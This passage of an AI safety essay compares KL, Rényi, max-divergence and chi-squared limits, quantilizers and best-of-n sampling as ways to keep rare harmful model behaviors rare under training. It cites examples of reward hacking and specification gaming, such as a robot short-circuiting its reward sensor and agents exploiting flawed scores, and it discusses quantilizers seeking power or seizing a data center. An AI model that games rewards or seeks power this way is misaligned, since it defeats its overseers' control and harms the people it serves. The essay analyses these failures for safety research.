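| 5 | 99.3% | 26.9% | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 51.6% | 0.47% | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 75% | 5.7% | 0.58% | 0.33% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 97% | 70% | 52% | 49% |
| 21 | over 99.9% | Certain | Certain | Certain | Certain |

Forward KL is KL(reference || policy), the usual KL divergence with the two policies swapped. The Rényi columns show divergences with orders between 1, which is KL divergence, and infinity, which is max-divergence.

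### Max-divergence

A max-divergence limit of B nats means that policy(y) ≤ exp(B) × reference(y) for every output y, so the same factor limits the probability of any event:

q ≤ exp(B) × p

Conversely, a developer who wants no event to become more than C times as likely needs to limit max-divergence to log C, because a looser limit would allow a larger increase for some event. This follows from *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010), which gives max-divergence as the log of the largest ratio between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

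The same argument works for costs. Multiply both sides of the inequality for each output by that output's cost, then add up over all outputs:

expected cost under the policy ≤ exp(B) × expected cost under the reference

Suppose an erased disk costs its owner $1,000 and the reference model erases a disk in one of every billion responses. The expected cost is a ten-thousandth of a cent per response. A 10-nat max-divergence limit lets that rise to about 2 cents, while a 10-nat KL budget lets it rise to $516. The max-divergence limit works even if the developer doesn't know which outputs are harmful or how much harm each one does.

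The exp(B) limit on the increase in average cost holds only if no output has a negative cost. If some outputs had a negative cost, meaning a benefit, a policy could exceed the limit by avoiding those outputs. The limit holds for heavy-tailed costs as long as their average under the reference is finite. The theorem by Kwa and colleagues, in which the average reward grows without limit at almost no KL divergence, therefore has no counterpart for max-divergence.

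A developer still needs an upper bound on p to turn the limit into a probability. With the earlier bound of three in a million, from a million clean samples, a 10-nat max-divergence limit guarantees a probability below 6.6 percent, compared with 82 percent for a 10-nat KL budget. The limit would have to be 3.5 nats to guarantee a probability below one in 10,000 from the same samples.

### Rényi divergences of intermediate order

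KL divergence is the mean of the log density ratio. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain that the mean is enough to bound ordinary averages, but that bounding rare events requires control of all the moments of the log density ratio (the averages of its powers). Rényi divergences of order a above 1 provide this by averaging a power of the density ratio itself:

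D_a(policy || reference) = 1/(a − 1) × log( sum over outputs y of reference(y) × ratio(y)^a )

A policy can raise a one-in-a-billion behavior to 10 percent, making it 100 million times as likely, with a KL divergence of as little as 1.75 nats. The order-2 divergence for that policy is much larger because it averages the probability ratios before taking the log. The behavior has a 10 percent weight in that average, so it contributes 10 million, which gives a divergence of 16.1 nats.

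To get the bound on q, we keep only the terms of the sum that belong to the event. The reference probabilities of those outputs add up to p, and their average ratio, weighted by the reference, is q/p. The function ratio^a curves upward, so its average over the event is at least (q/p)^a. The sum is therefore at least p × (q/p)^a. If D_a is at most B, the sum is also at most exp((a − 1)B), and rearranging gives

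q ≤ (exp(B) × p)^((a − 1)/a)

The exponent approaches 1 as a grows, which turns the formula into the max-divergence bound, and approaches 0 as a falls to 1, which makes the bound useless. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) and *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) both prove this inequality as a lemma, using Hölder's inequality.

Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, uses the formula above to describe the risk people take by letting a database include their records. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing results from a database without revealing much about any one person in it. Its strictest form limits the max-divergence to ε, so one person's record can change the probability of any bad outcome by at most a factor of exp(ε). Mironov's version limits a Rényi divergence instead, and the formula gives this weaker guarantee.

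He relaxed the strict form because it rules out some useful methods, such as adding bell-curve noise to the results. Two bell curves of the same width, one standard deviation apart, have a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, an order-2 divergence of 1 nat and an order-10 divergence of 5 nats. Their max-divergence is infinite because the density ratio grows without limit in the tail. Birrell and colleagues face the same difficulty with a model of lithium-ion battery failure times. They want to test the model against alternatives in which early failures are much more common, and a cap on the density ratio would exclude those alternatives.

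### What order 2 protects against

The order-2 divergence is log(1 + chi-squared), as van Erven and Harremoës note. Chi-squared is a standard statistical measure of the difference between two distributions. Here it equals the average, over the reference's outputs, of (ratio − 1)². A limit on one is therefore a limit on the other, and 10 nats at order 2 corresponds to a chi-squared of about 22,000. In terms of chi-squared, the highest possible q is exactly

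q = p + square root of ( chi-squared × p × (1 − p) )

as long as this is no more than 1.

Because of the square root, limiting the order-2 divergence works well for stopping a rare behavior from becoming common, but poorly for keeping it as rare as it was. The next table gives the largest budget, in nats, that keeps a one-in-a-billion behavior below a chosen probability.

| Behavior must stay below | Forward KL | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Max-divergence |
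|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2.4 | 11.5 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 0.000006 | 0.001 | 6.9 |

At the 1 percent level, the budget under order 2 is almost three-quarters of the budget under max-divergence, but at the one-in-a-million level it is about 7,000 times smaller than the max-divergence budget.

The rarer the event, the larger the relative increase that a chi-squared limit allows. With a chi-squared of 1, or 0.69 nats, a one-in-a-billion event can become about 32,000 times as likely, and a one-in-a-trillion event a million times as likely. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, found the same scaling when studying how much a rare event's probability p changes, in relative terms, when a model's parameters change slightly. They call the standard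 bound, which uses a variance and grows as 1 over the square root of p, "rather useless" for rare events. Their replacement uses the full range of moments.

A limit at order 2 also protects much less when the reference is updated between stages of training. Suppose training has two stages, each limited to 5 nats from the previous policy. At order 2, a one-in-a-billion behavior can reach 0.04 percent in the first stage and 24 percent in the second, although a single 10-nat stage would keep it below half a percent. With max-divergence, the behavior can reach about one in 45,000 whether training uses two 5-nat stages or one 10-nat stage. With KL, it can reach 27 percent in the first stage and certainty in the second.

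For costs, Hölder's inequality again gives a bound, which Birrell and colleagues state in a general form. At order 2, the expected cost under the policy is at most the square root of the product of exp(B) and the reference's average squared cost. That average is infinite for the power-law tail in the earlier examples, where the chance of exceeding t is 1/t², so an order-2 limit gives no guarantee there. Any order above 2 does give one, because the bound then needs only the average of the cost raised to a power below 2, which is finite for that tail.

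### Certainty takes 20.7 nats at every order

Conditioning a policy on a behavior of probability p multiplies the probability of every output that shows the behavior by 1/p. Because this ratio is constant, the conditioned policy is log(1/p) nats from the original at every Rényi order, which van Erven and Harremoës give as their first example. No policy that makes the behavior certain has a smaller divergence from the original.

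For a one-in-a-billion behavior, a 21-nat max-divergence limit is therefore no safer than a 21-nat KL budget, because both allow the behavior to become certain. Max-divergence is safer only for budgets below log(1/p), and only slightly safer near the top of that range. At 20 nats, it still lets the behavior reach a probability of 49 percent. At 10 nats, the highest probability it allows is more than 20,000 times lower than the highest KL allows.

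A penalty doesn't cap the divergence. If a one-in-a-billion behavior has a reward advantage D greater than 20.7 times beta, making it certain scores higher than staying at the reference. This is true whether the penalty uses KL or max-divergence.

Below that threshold, the order does affect how often the behavior appears. When D is 16 times beta, the best policy under a KL penalty shows the behavior in 0.9 percent of outputs, while under a max-divergence penalty the rate stays at one in a billion. But the switch at the threshold is even more abrupt under the max-divergence penalty, because the rate jumps straight from one in a billion to certainty.

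### Forward KL and total variation

Forward KL averages over the reference's outputs instead of the new policy's. The reference almost never produces the rare behavior, so making that behavior more common adds almost nothing to the average, and the divergence comes almost entirely from ordinary outputs becoming less common. If the new policy shows the behavior 99 percent of the time, ordinary outputs are a hundredth as likely as before, and the divergence is about log 100, or 4.6 nats. The result is the same whether the reference shows the behavior once in a billion outputs, once in a trillion or never. Complete certainty would take an infinite divergence, because ordinary outputs would become impossible.

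Forward KL matters because training a model to imitate people minimizes it. Cohen and colleagues note that an imitator can be counted on to make the divergence small only in this direction. By this measure, an imitator could be within 0.01 nats of a trusted person and still, 1 percent of the time, do something the person would never do.

Total variation distance measures only how much probability has moved, so under a limit of t, a behavior with probability p can rise to at most p + t. A limit of 0.1 therefore allows a one-in-a-billion behavior to reach 10 percent.

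Cohen and colleagues prove that the policy that earns the most reward within such a limit only makes an action more likely than the base policy does if the action is reward-optimal, meaning that it allows the highest achievable future reward. To see why, suppose the policy made some other action more likely. We could then move a little of that action's probability to an optimal one. This would bring the policy closer to the base policy on the first action and move it away by at most the same amount on the second, so the total distance would not grow. But the expected reward would rise, so the policy we started with could not have earned the most reward.

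The theorem holds even if the base policy is the trusted person rather than an imitation. This is a problem if harmful behavior scores highest under a flawed reward, which is the case the limit is supposed to guard against. With a KL penalty, by contrast, the best policy also favors outputs with good but not maximal reward, and gives them more weight if they were common under the base policy.

A tiny limit on total variation can keep every rare behavior rare. With a limit of one in a million, training can raise any event's probability by at most one in a million. But training can then change the policy's response in at most one case in a million, so there would be almost no reason to train.

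Some researchers want a weaker penalty on rare outputs. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *CARE-RFT* that KL regularization holds back useful reasoning because the penalty has no upper limit when the reference gives a token very low probability. In experiments on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the KL term raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 51 to 61 percent but lowered it on TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, from 48 to 35 percent. Their method measures the policy's divergence from a blend of the policy and the reference. If the policy makes up a share α of the blend, no token can be more than 1/α times as likely under the policy as under the blend, which limits the penalty.

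The divergence at each token is then at most log(1/α). With α at 0.8, a value Li and colleagues use to illustrate the method, this is 0.22 nats. Suppose a one-in-a-billion behavior depends on a single choice of token, and beta is 0.1. Making the behavior certain is worthwhile if it raises the reward by 0.022, compared with 2.07 under an ordinary KL penalty. Li and colleagues report that the method matches the reasoning gains of training without a KL penalty while keeping the model's reliability, but they did not test for rare harmful behavior.

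### Two guarantees against copying

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, apply both max-divergence and KL divergence to a different kind of rare event, the reproduction of a copyrighted work. A generative model may reproduce a work from its training data, but a model trained without that work, which they call a safe model, could do so only by accident, with a probability that usually shrinks exponentially with the work's length. They call a model "k-near access-free" if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work, its output distribution is within k bits of the corresponding safe model's.

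If the measure is max-divergence, they get the bound derived above, with powers of 2 because they work in bits:

q ≤ 2^k × p

Suppose the safe model would write a passage with probability 2^−300. Without further assumptions, a model within 50 bits of it by max-divergence writes the passage with probability at most 2^−250, but a model within 50 bits by KL divergence could write it 17 percent of the time.

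Their guarantee for KL divergence therefore needs an extra condition. The log density ratio must be concentrated, meaning that it stays within a fraction ε of its mean except with probability δ. Then

q ≤ 2^((1 + ε)k) × p + δ

All but a fraction δ of the model's outputs have a density ratio of at most 2^((1 + ε)k), so the max-divergence argument applies to them. The remaining outputs can add at most δ to the event's probability.

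A policy that makes a rare behavior common violates this condition. Of the policies that raise a one-in-a-billion behavior to 52 percent, the one with the lowest KL divergence has a mean log density ratio of 10 nats. The log ratio is 20.1 for outputs that show the behavior and −0.7 for the rest, so no output is near the mean. A small ε excludes every output, which makes δ 100 percent. An ε just large enough to include the outputs that show the behavior makes the first term 52 percent and δ 48 percent. The bound is at least 100 percent for every ε.

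The lemma is more informative for the policy that shows the behavior 10 percent of the time, but only because of δ. The log ratio is 18.4 for the behavior and −0.1 otherwise, with a mean of 1.75 nats. Setting ε to 1.1 includes all the ordinary outputs and excludes the behavior. The first term is then negligible, and δ is 10 percent, which is the frequency of the behavior. To use the lemma, a developer has to know δ, so they must bound how often the density ratio is extreme instead of bounding the rare event directly. Sampling can't establish that bound either if extreme ratios are rare enough.

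The log density ratio is more likely to concentrate around its mean when the policy's divergence comes from many small changes spread over a long text. Its distribution is then roughly a bell curve whose variance is twice its mean. But at a mean of 10 nats the standard deviation is 4.5, so the log ratio still varies a lot between outputs. Such a policy can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to about 6 percent if the event is an unusually large accumulation of the choices the policy favors, which is much less than 52 percent but still not rare.

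Vyas and colleagues compare their two bounds to the two main forms of differential privacy, the strict form and the form that adds a δ. Mironov's criticism of the second form applies here too. A small δ can mean that the protection weakens gradually in unusual cases or that it fails completely with probability δ, and it's impossible to tell which from δ alone.

### Chi-squared penalties in training

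Two recent methods replace or supplement the KL penalty with chi-squared. Their guarantees are about average reward, but one of them also implies a strong limit on rare events.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking as training on a proxy reward and ending with less true reward than the base policy earned. They assume that the proxy and the true reward are correlated on the base policy's behavior. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the change in average true reward. The bound rises with the gain in proxy reward and falls with the square root of chi-squared, and a weaker correlation makes the chi-squared term larger. They explain chi-squared's advantage over KL by noting that its penalty grows exponentially with an output's log density ratio, while KL's grows linearly.

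They tested the idea on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a simple grid game and RLHF, with five runs for each setting. In the RLHF tests, a larger reward model provided the true reward.

| Training method, RLHF | Median true reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | 9.16 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Proxy reward, chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

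Most of the benefit came from having a penalty at all. Chi-squared and KL differed by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. In insulin dosing, the choice of measure also mattered less than what Laidlaw and colleagues penalized. Penalizing changes in the states and actions the policy visits worked far better than penalizing changes in its choice of action at each state, because a small change in dosing can lead to very different glucose levels.

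A rare disaster has little effect on the correlation that the theorem depends on. If it happens once in a billion outputs under the base policy and is a thousand standard deviations worse than average, it adds only 0.1 percent to the variance of the true reward. The proxy could therefore be well correlated with the true reward and still give the disaster a high score.

Their penalty uses the square root of chi-squared, which is about 31,600 for a policy that makes a one-in-a-billion behavior certain. For that policy to beat staying at the reference, its extra reward would have to exceed 31,600 times the penalty coefficient, compared with 20.7 times for KL. But in RLHF, they tested coefficients as small as a ten-thousandth of the proxy reward's standard deviation. With a coefficient that small, making the behavior certain would be worthwhile if it scored more than about 3.2 standard deviations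 above average.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of the DPO objective to combine a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty. It is meant to stop the policy from exploiting errors caused by too little preference data. They prove that it can compete with any policy that the data covers well, even if the data covers other policies badly.

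They compared the two methods on summarizing Reddit posts. With a beta of 0.05 and one pass through the data, their method won 56.5 percent of comparisons and DPO won 55.8 percent. With a beta of 0.005 and four passes, their method still won 51.6 percent, while DPO fell to 0.5 percent.

The best policy under their combined penalty also obeys a density-ratio cap. For every output it satisfies

ratio + log(ratio) = (reward − constant) / beta

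At least one output must have a ratio of 1 or less, so the left side is at most 1 for that output. If rewards span a range R, the left side can be at most R/beta higher for any other output, so no ratio can exceed 1 + R/beta. With a KL penalty alone, the cap is exp(R/beta).

| Beta, with R = 1 | Cap under KL alone | Cap under KL and chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 21 |
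| 0.005 | about 10^87 | 201 |

With a beta of 0.005, the combined penalty keeps a one-in-a-billion behavior below about one in 5 million, whatever rewards within the range it and the other behaviors receive. The KL penalty alone does not keep the behavior rare at that beta. A chi-squared penalty behaves so differently from the Rényi penalties above because it leaves out the logarithm. For a policy that makes the behavior certain, the order-2 Rényi divergence is 20.7 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about a billion.

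The cap applies to the policy that best balances reward against the penalty. Huang and colleagues limit how far the trained policy can depart from this optimum by clipping the rewards the trained policy implies. But their experiments measure which summaries a judge prefers and don't count rare outputs.

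## Do quantilizers and best-of-n sampling keep rare behaviors rare?

Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling both limit how much more likely any output can become. The limit comes from how they choose outputs, so there is no penalty to tune. A quantilizer that samples from the best 1 percent of the reference's outputs makes any output at most 100 times more likely, so a one-in-a-billion behavior occurs at most once in 10 million outputs on average. Best-of-100 has the same limit.

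Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers as an alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. MIRI's post announcing her work, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the good actions that a trusted policy might plausibly have taken.

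### How a quantilizer chooses

To build a quantilizer, we rank the reference's possible outputs by score and go down the list until the outputs we have passed add up to a fraction f of the reference's probability. The quantilizer samples from those outputs and never produces the others:

- quantilizer(y) = reference(y)/f if y scores above the cutoff
- quantilizer(y) = 0 if y scores below it
- an output exactly at the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over

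Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the leftover probability is at most reference(y)/f. No output therefore has a density ratio above 1/f. At f = 1, the quantilizer is the reference. As f approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer over the outputs the reference could produce.

Apart from ties at the cutoff, a quantilizer is the conditioned policy for the event "the score is in the top fraction f", so its KL divergence and max-divergence are both log(1/f). When f is 0.01, both are 4.6 nats, and the probability of a one-in-a-billion behavior can rise to at most one in 10 million. Some other policies with the same KL divergence show the behavior in 25 percent of outputs.

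A language model has too many possible outputs to list, but we can approximate a quantilizer by sampling. We draw 1,000 outputs from the reference, score them, and return one of the best ten at random. The cap still holds exactly. If the behavior has probability p, the 1,000 draws contain 1,000 × p examples of it on average, and each has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned. The probability of returning the behavior is therefore at most 100 × p, whatever the scores are.

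### The guarantee, and why no other policy improves on it

Suppose each output has some cost that the score leaves out, and that no cost is negative. As with any density-ratio cap, the limit on each output carries over to the average cost:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/f) × expected cost of the reference

A quantilizer with f = 0.1 causes at most ten times as much harm on average as its reference distribution, and one with f = 0.01 causes at most a hundred times as much.

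Taylor also proved that among all policies that satisfy this inequality for every possible cost, the quantilizer has the highest expected score. Any such policy must satisfy the inequality for the cost that is 1 on a single output y and 0 everywhere else, which gives policy(y) ≤ reference(y)/f. Since y can be any output, the policy must obey the density-ratio cap on every output. The quantilizer maximizes expected score under that cap because it gives the top-scoring output as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

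Carey's version of the result also covers policies with no deliberate cap on their density ratio. If a policy's largest density ratio is C, then under some cost function it does no better than the guarantee for a quantilizer with f = 1/C. For example, a policy that raises a one-in-a-billion behavior to 10 percent can be 1.75 nats from the reference, but its largest ratio is 100 million. Its worst case is therefore at least as bad as that of a quantilizer with f at one in 100 million, which is 18.4 nats from the reference.

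The inequality can also help in choosing f. Suppose the score is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that it overstates the true value of the reference's outputs by 0.01 on average. The average true value of the quantilizer's outputs is then at least their average score minus 0.01/f.

| f | Average score | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.65 |
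| 0.03 | 2.27 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best at an f of about 0.03. A smaller f adds little to the score, while the possible hidden loss keeps growing in proportion to 1/f. These are worst cases, and if the errors in the score are unrelated to how high it is, the true value could easily be higher at f = 0.001 than at 0.03.

### Best-of-n

The forum page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. Developers already use a similar method, best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the reference and returns the one with the highest score.

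Best-of-n can only return a behavior that appears among its n draws, and the chance of that is at most n × p, where p is the behavior's probability in a single draw. With n = 1,000, a one-in-a-billion behavior has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being returned, even if it scores far higher than everything else.

To get the KL divergence, let u be the fraction of the reference's outputs that score lower than a given output. That output wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has a probability of u^(n − 1), and it could be any of the n draws. Its density ratio is therefore n × u^(n − 1), which rises to n for the very best outputs. The log of this is log n + (n − 1) × log u. For the winning output, log u averages −1/n, so

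KL(best-of-n || reference) = log n − (n − 1)/n

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves under fairly general conditions that this formula is an upper limit on the divergence, though several earlier papers assumed that it always holds exactly. Best-of-n reaches the limit when scores vary continuously and no two outputs have the same score. Ties lower the divergence. If every output had the same score, best-of-n would match the reference and the divergence would be zero.

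The next table compares best-of-n with the policy that makes a one-in-a-billion behavior as common as possible at the same KL divergence.

| n | KL in nats | Highest probability, best-of-n | Highest probability, any policy with that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1 in 250 million | 3.9% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1 in 10 million | 20% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1 in a million | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1 in 1,000 | 65% |
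| 1,000,000,000 | 19.7 | 63% | 96% |

The two policies in each row have the same KL divergence from the reference but different Rényi divergences at higher orders. Mroueh gives an upper bound for best-of-n at every order. For n = 1,000, the bound is 6.2 nats at order 2 and 6.7 at order 10, and it approaches log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, as the order grows. The policy that raises the behavior to 32 percent has a max-divergence (the Rényi divergence at infinite order) of 19.6 nats.

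Best-of-1,000 can differ drastically from the reference by other measures that have no bearing on how common a rare behavior can become. Its total variation distance can reach 0.99 out of a possible 1, and its forward KL can reach 992 nats, because it almost never returns the outputs that the reference usually gives.

Best-of-n has a lower average score than the quantilizer with the same cap, as Taylor's theorem implies. When scores follow a bell curve, best-of-100 averages 2.51 standard deviations above the reference and the quantilizer with f = 0.01 averages 2.67. Best-of-100 averages less because about 37 percent of the time none of its draws is in the reference's top 1 percent.

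### Is a KL penalty a form of quantilization?

Some people who work on AI alignment regard the KL penalty as a mathematically neater quantilizer, which language-model developers happened to adopt because their models wrote gibberish without it. The two methods are similar in that both start from a trusted distribution and move probability toward higher scores, and neither can produce an output to which that distribution gives zero probability.

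When the reward is pass or fail, the best policy under a KL penalty can coincide with a quantilizer. Suppose a program gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, and the reference policy is right a tenth of the time. As beta goes to zero, the best policy under the penalty approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers, which is a quantilizer with f = 0.1. A one-in-a-billion answer that passes the check but sabotages the user's code then becomes at most ten times as likely.

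With graded scores, a quantilizer uses only the ranking of the outputs, while the best policy under the KL penalty also depends on the size of the reward. In the earlier example with beta at 0.1, a one-in-a-billion behavior with a reward advantage of 2.5 reached a probability of 98.6 percent. A quantilizer with f = 0.01 keeps that behavior at or below one in 10 million, however large its reward advantage.

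The difference appears even when no unusual behavior scores far above everything else. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and we choose beta so that the best policy under the penalty is 4.6 nats from the reference, like the quantilizer with f = 0.01.

| | Quantilizer, f = 0.01 | Best policy under a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference | 4.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
| Average score, in standard deviations | 2.67 | 3.03 |
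| Outputs in the reference's top billionth | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 660 |

The KL penalty gives a 14 percent higher average score, but it produces outputs from the extreme tail about 15,000 times as often. If the score is a learned reward model, that tail is where its errors are likely to be worst. (It may also contain the best outputs, which a cap holds back just as firmly.)

For bounded rewards, a theorem by Mroueh gives an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, with n set to exp(K), from the policy that earns the most reward within a KL budget of K nats. This bound can be too large to show that the two policies are close. It contains a factor of exp(−K/2), which shrinks as the budget grows, but also a factor that grows exponentially as beta falls. If K is 10 and a one-in-a-billion behavior earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns −1, the bound is about 190 million nats.

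The actual divergence in this example is only 0.73 nats, even though the best policy within the budget shows the behavior 52 percent of the time and best-of-n shows it about once in 45,000 outputs. It is small because it averages over best-of-n's outputs, which almost never show the behavior.

### Quantilizers when some rewards are false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that observe false rewards in some situations. One example is a house robot that discovers it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower. An ordinary agent would stay there permanently.

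Everitt and colleagues' simplest quantilizing agent visits every state (every situation it can be in), picks one at random from those where the observed reward is at least some threshold, and stays there. The reference is a uniform choice over all states. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, at most 0.1 percent of states have a false reward, and for any value t, at least a fraction 1 − t of states have a true reward of t or more. The best threshold is then 0.968, and at least 3.2 percent of states meet it. This makes the agent at most about 32 times as likely as the reference to pick any given state, so it ends up in a state with a false reward at most 3.2 percent of the time. It loses at most 6 percent of the achievable reward, including what it gives up by settling for any reward above 0.968. Everitt and colleagues prove that under the same conditions, agents that maximize the observed reward,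 or their best estimate of the true reward, can lose nearly all of the achievable reward.

Randomness helps a quantilizer because false rewards tend to be in the states a maximizer would choose. If corrupt states were scattered at random among the high-scoring ones, a maximizer would do as well on average as a quantilizer. In a boat-racing game that Everitt and colleagues discuss, an agent learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20 percent more than winning, so a quantilizer that accepted the lower score could choose from a wide range of winning strategies.

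They tested the idea on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method. Its softmax version chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their estimated value.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
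|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Empty tiles were worth 0.1, so all three thresholds admit only the goals and the corrupt tile. A uniform choice among those would earn 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results with two and four goals are close to these values. With one goal, runs at the higher thresholds earned far less than 0.45, so something other than the quantilizing rule must have affected them. Individual runs also varied a lot, since each one mostly ended either on a goal or on the corrupt tile.

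Everitt and colleagues argue that softmax has no similar guarantee. In their example, one action leads to an honest state worth slightly less than 1, and many other actions lead to a single corrupt state that appears to be worth 1. Softmax nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, and their quantilizer does so half the time. But part of this difference comes from the reference distribution. Softmax chooses among actions, most of which lead to the corrupt state, while their quantilizer chooses between the two states. A quantilizer that started from a uniform choice of actions would end up in the corrupt state too.

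They find the same problem when an agent can't stay in one place. Sampling from the highest-scoring strategies fails if most of them pass through the same corrupt state. Passing through that state is then common among the reference's strategies, so a density-ratio cap doesn't prevent it. Their general version picks strategies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. They call it impractical because the agent would first have to evaluate every possible strategy.

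### Quantilizers trained on human play

Carey built quantilizers from recordings of people playing three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. For each task, he ranked the recordings by that score, kept the top fraction, and trained a neural network to imitate those recordings. The fractions ranged from a half to a hundredth.

| Task | Recordings | Flawed score | What the score-maximizing agent did |
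|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the figure leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | The score in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers indefinitely |

The quantilizers had a higher true score than the maximizer in all three tasks, but in two of them they did somewhat worse than plain imitation of all the recordings. In the third task, Hopper, the quantilizer with f = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while those with larger fractions did hardly any better.

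This pattern doesn't match the theory, which gives a guarantee only for Video Pinball, where the hidden part of the reward is a penalty and so is never positive. One possible reason is the amount of data. The top hundredth of 3,835 recordings is about 38, but the top hundredth of 380 is only about 4, which is very little to train a network on. Also, the guarantee holds only for the exact quantilizer. A network trained to imitate the selected recordings can do things that no recording contains, and this training doesn't cap the density ratio.

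I read these experiments as evidence that imitating good examples avoids the worst exploits of a flawed score. They measured average scores with five training runs per agent, so they can't show whether a one-in-a-billion behavior stayed rare.

### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with fewer choices?

A skeptic could argue that quantilizing is the same as limiting how much an optimizer may output, a safety approach that AI researchers had already considered and found inadequate. Suppose we write down a long list of random draws from the reference. An output in the top fraction f will usually appear within the first few multiples of 1/f entries, so specifying its position takes about log2(1/f) bits, plus a small constant. An optimizer limited to that many bits could therefore point to an output as good as the quantilizer's. The log2(1/f) term is under 7 bits at f = 0.01 and about 30 bits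 at f = one in a billion.

This is correct about scores, and it usefully conveys how much selection a quantilizer does. But the safety of the few-bit optimizer depends on what it chooses from. If the list contains 100 fresh draws from a trusted reference, the optimizer is best-of-100, and a one-in-a-billion behavior has at most a one-in-10-million chance of appearing in the list. If someone else wrote the list, or the optimizer can send any 7-bit message to a machine that will act on it, one of the options may be a disaster that the trusted reference would almost never cause, and the optimizer can pick it every time. The number of bits is the same in both cases, but the density ratio is capped only when the options are drawn from the reference.

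The objection applies when f is very small. A quantilizer, like any other policy, can make a one-in-a-billion behavior certain with thirty bits of selection.

### Could a quantilizer still seek power?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that many kinds of decision-maker keep their options open and gain control over their surroundings for most of the goals one could give them. The result covers quantilizers as well as perfect maximizers.

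They illustrate the argument with a simplified game in which Pac-Man can die to a nearby ghost, or avoid it and reach either a cherry or an apple. For each goal that ranks death highest, swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's produces two goals that rank a fruit highest, so most goals favor staying alive. If the reference reaches each of the three endings equally often, a quantilizer with f = 1/3 always picks the top-ranked ending, so it also stays alive under most goals.

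With a different reference, the tendency can be very weak. If the reference dies to the ghost 98 percent of the time, a quantilizer with f = 0.5 survives at most twice as often as the reference, or 4 percent of the time, whatever its goal. Similarly, if a trusted reference tries to seize control of a data center in one of every billion plans, a quantilizer with f = 0.01 does so in at most one of every 10 million, even if seizing control would serve nearly every goal.

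MIRI makes this reply in general terms and extends it to the worry that a quantilizer might build a maximizer to do its work. An agent that only seeks a good enough result could reasonably do that, because a maximizer would deliver one. But for a quantilizer, building a maximizer is an action with a reference probability like any other, and if that probability is low, the quantilizer will rarely do it.

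The reply fails for ways of gaining power that are common under the reference distribution. People often acquire more money than a task needs, or arrange things so that others can't easily interrupt them. If 1 percent of plans drawn from the reference distribution include such steps, and those plans score highest, a quantilizer with f = 0.01 will always choose one of them.

### What if the reference is already costly?

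The guarantee limits a quantilizer's expected cost to a multiple of the reference's, so it is useful only if the reference's expected cost is small. Suppose the reference causes a trillion-dollar disaster once in a billion outputs, for an expected cost of $1,000 per output. A quantilizer with f = 0.01 could cause the disaster as often as once in 10 million outputs, which would raise the expected cost to $100,000 per output. That rate may be far too high for a disaster that large.

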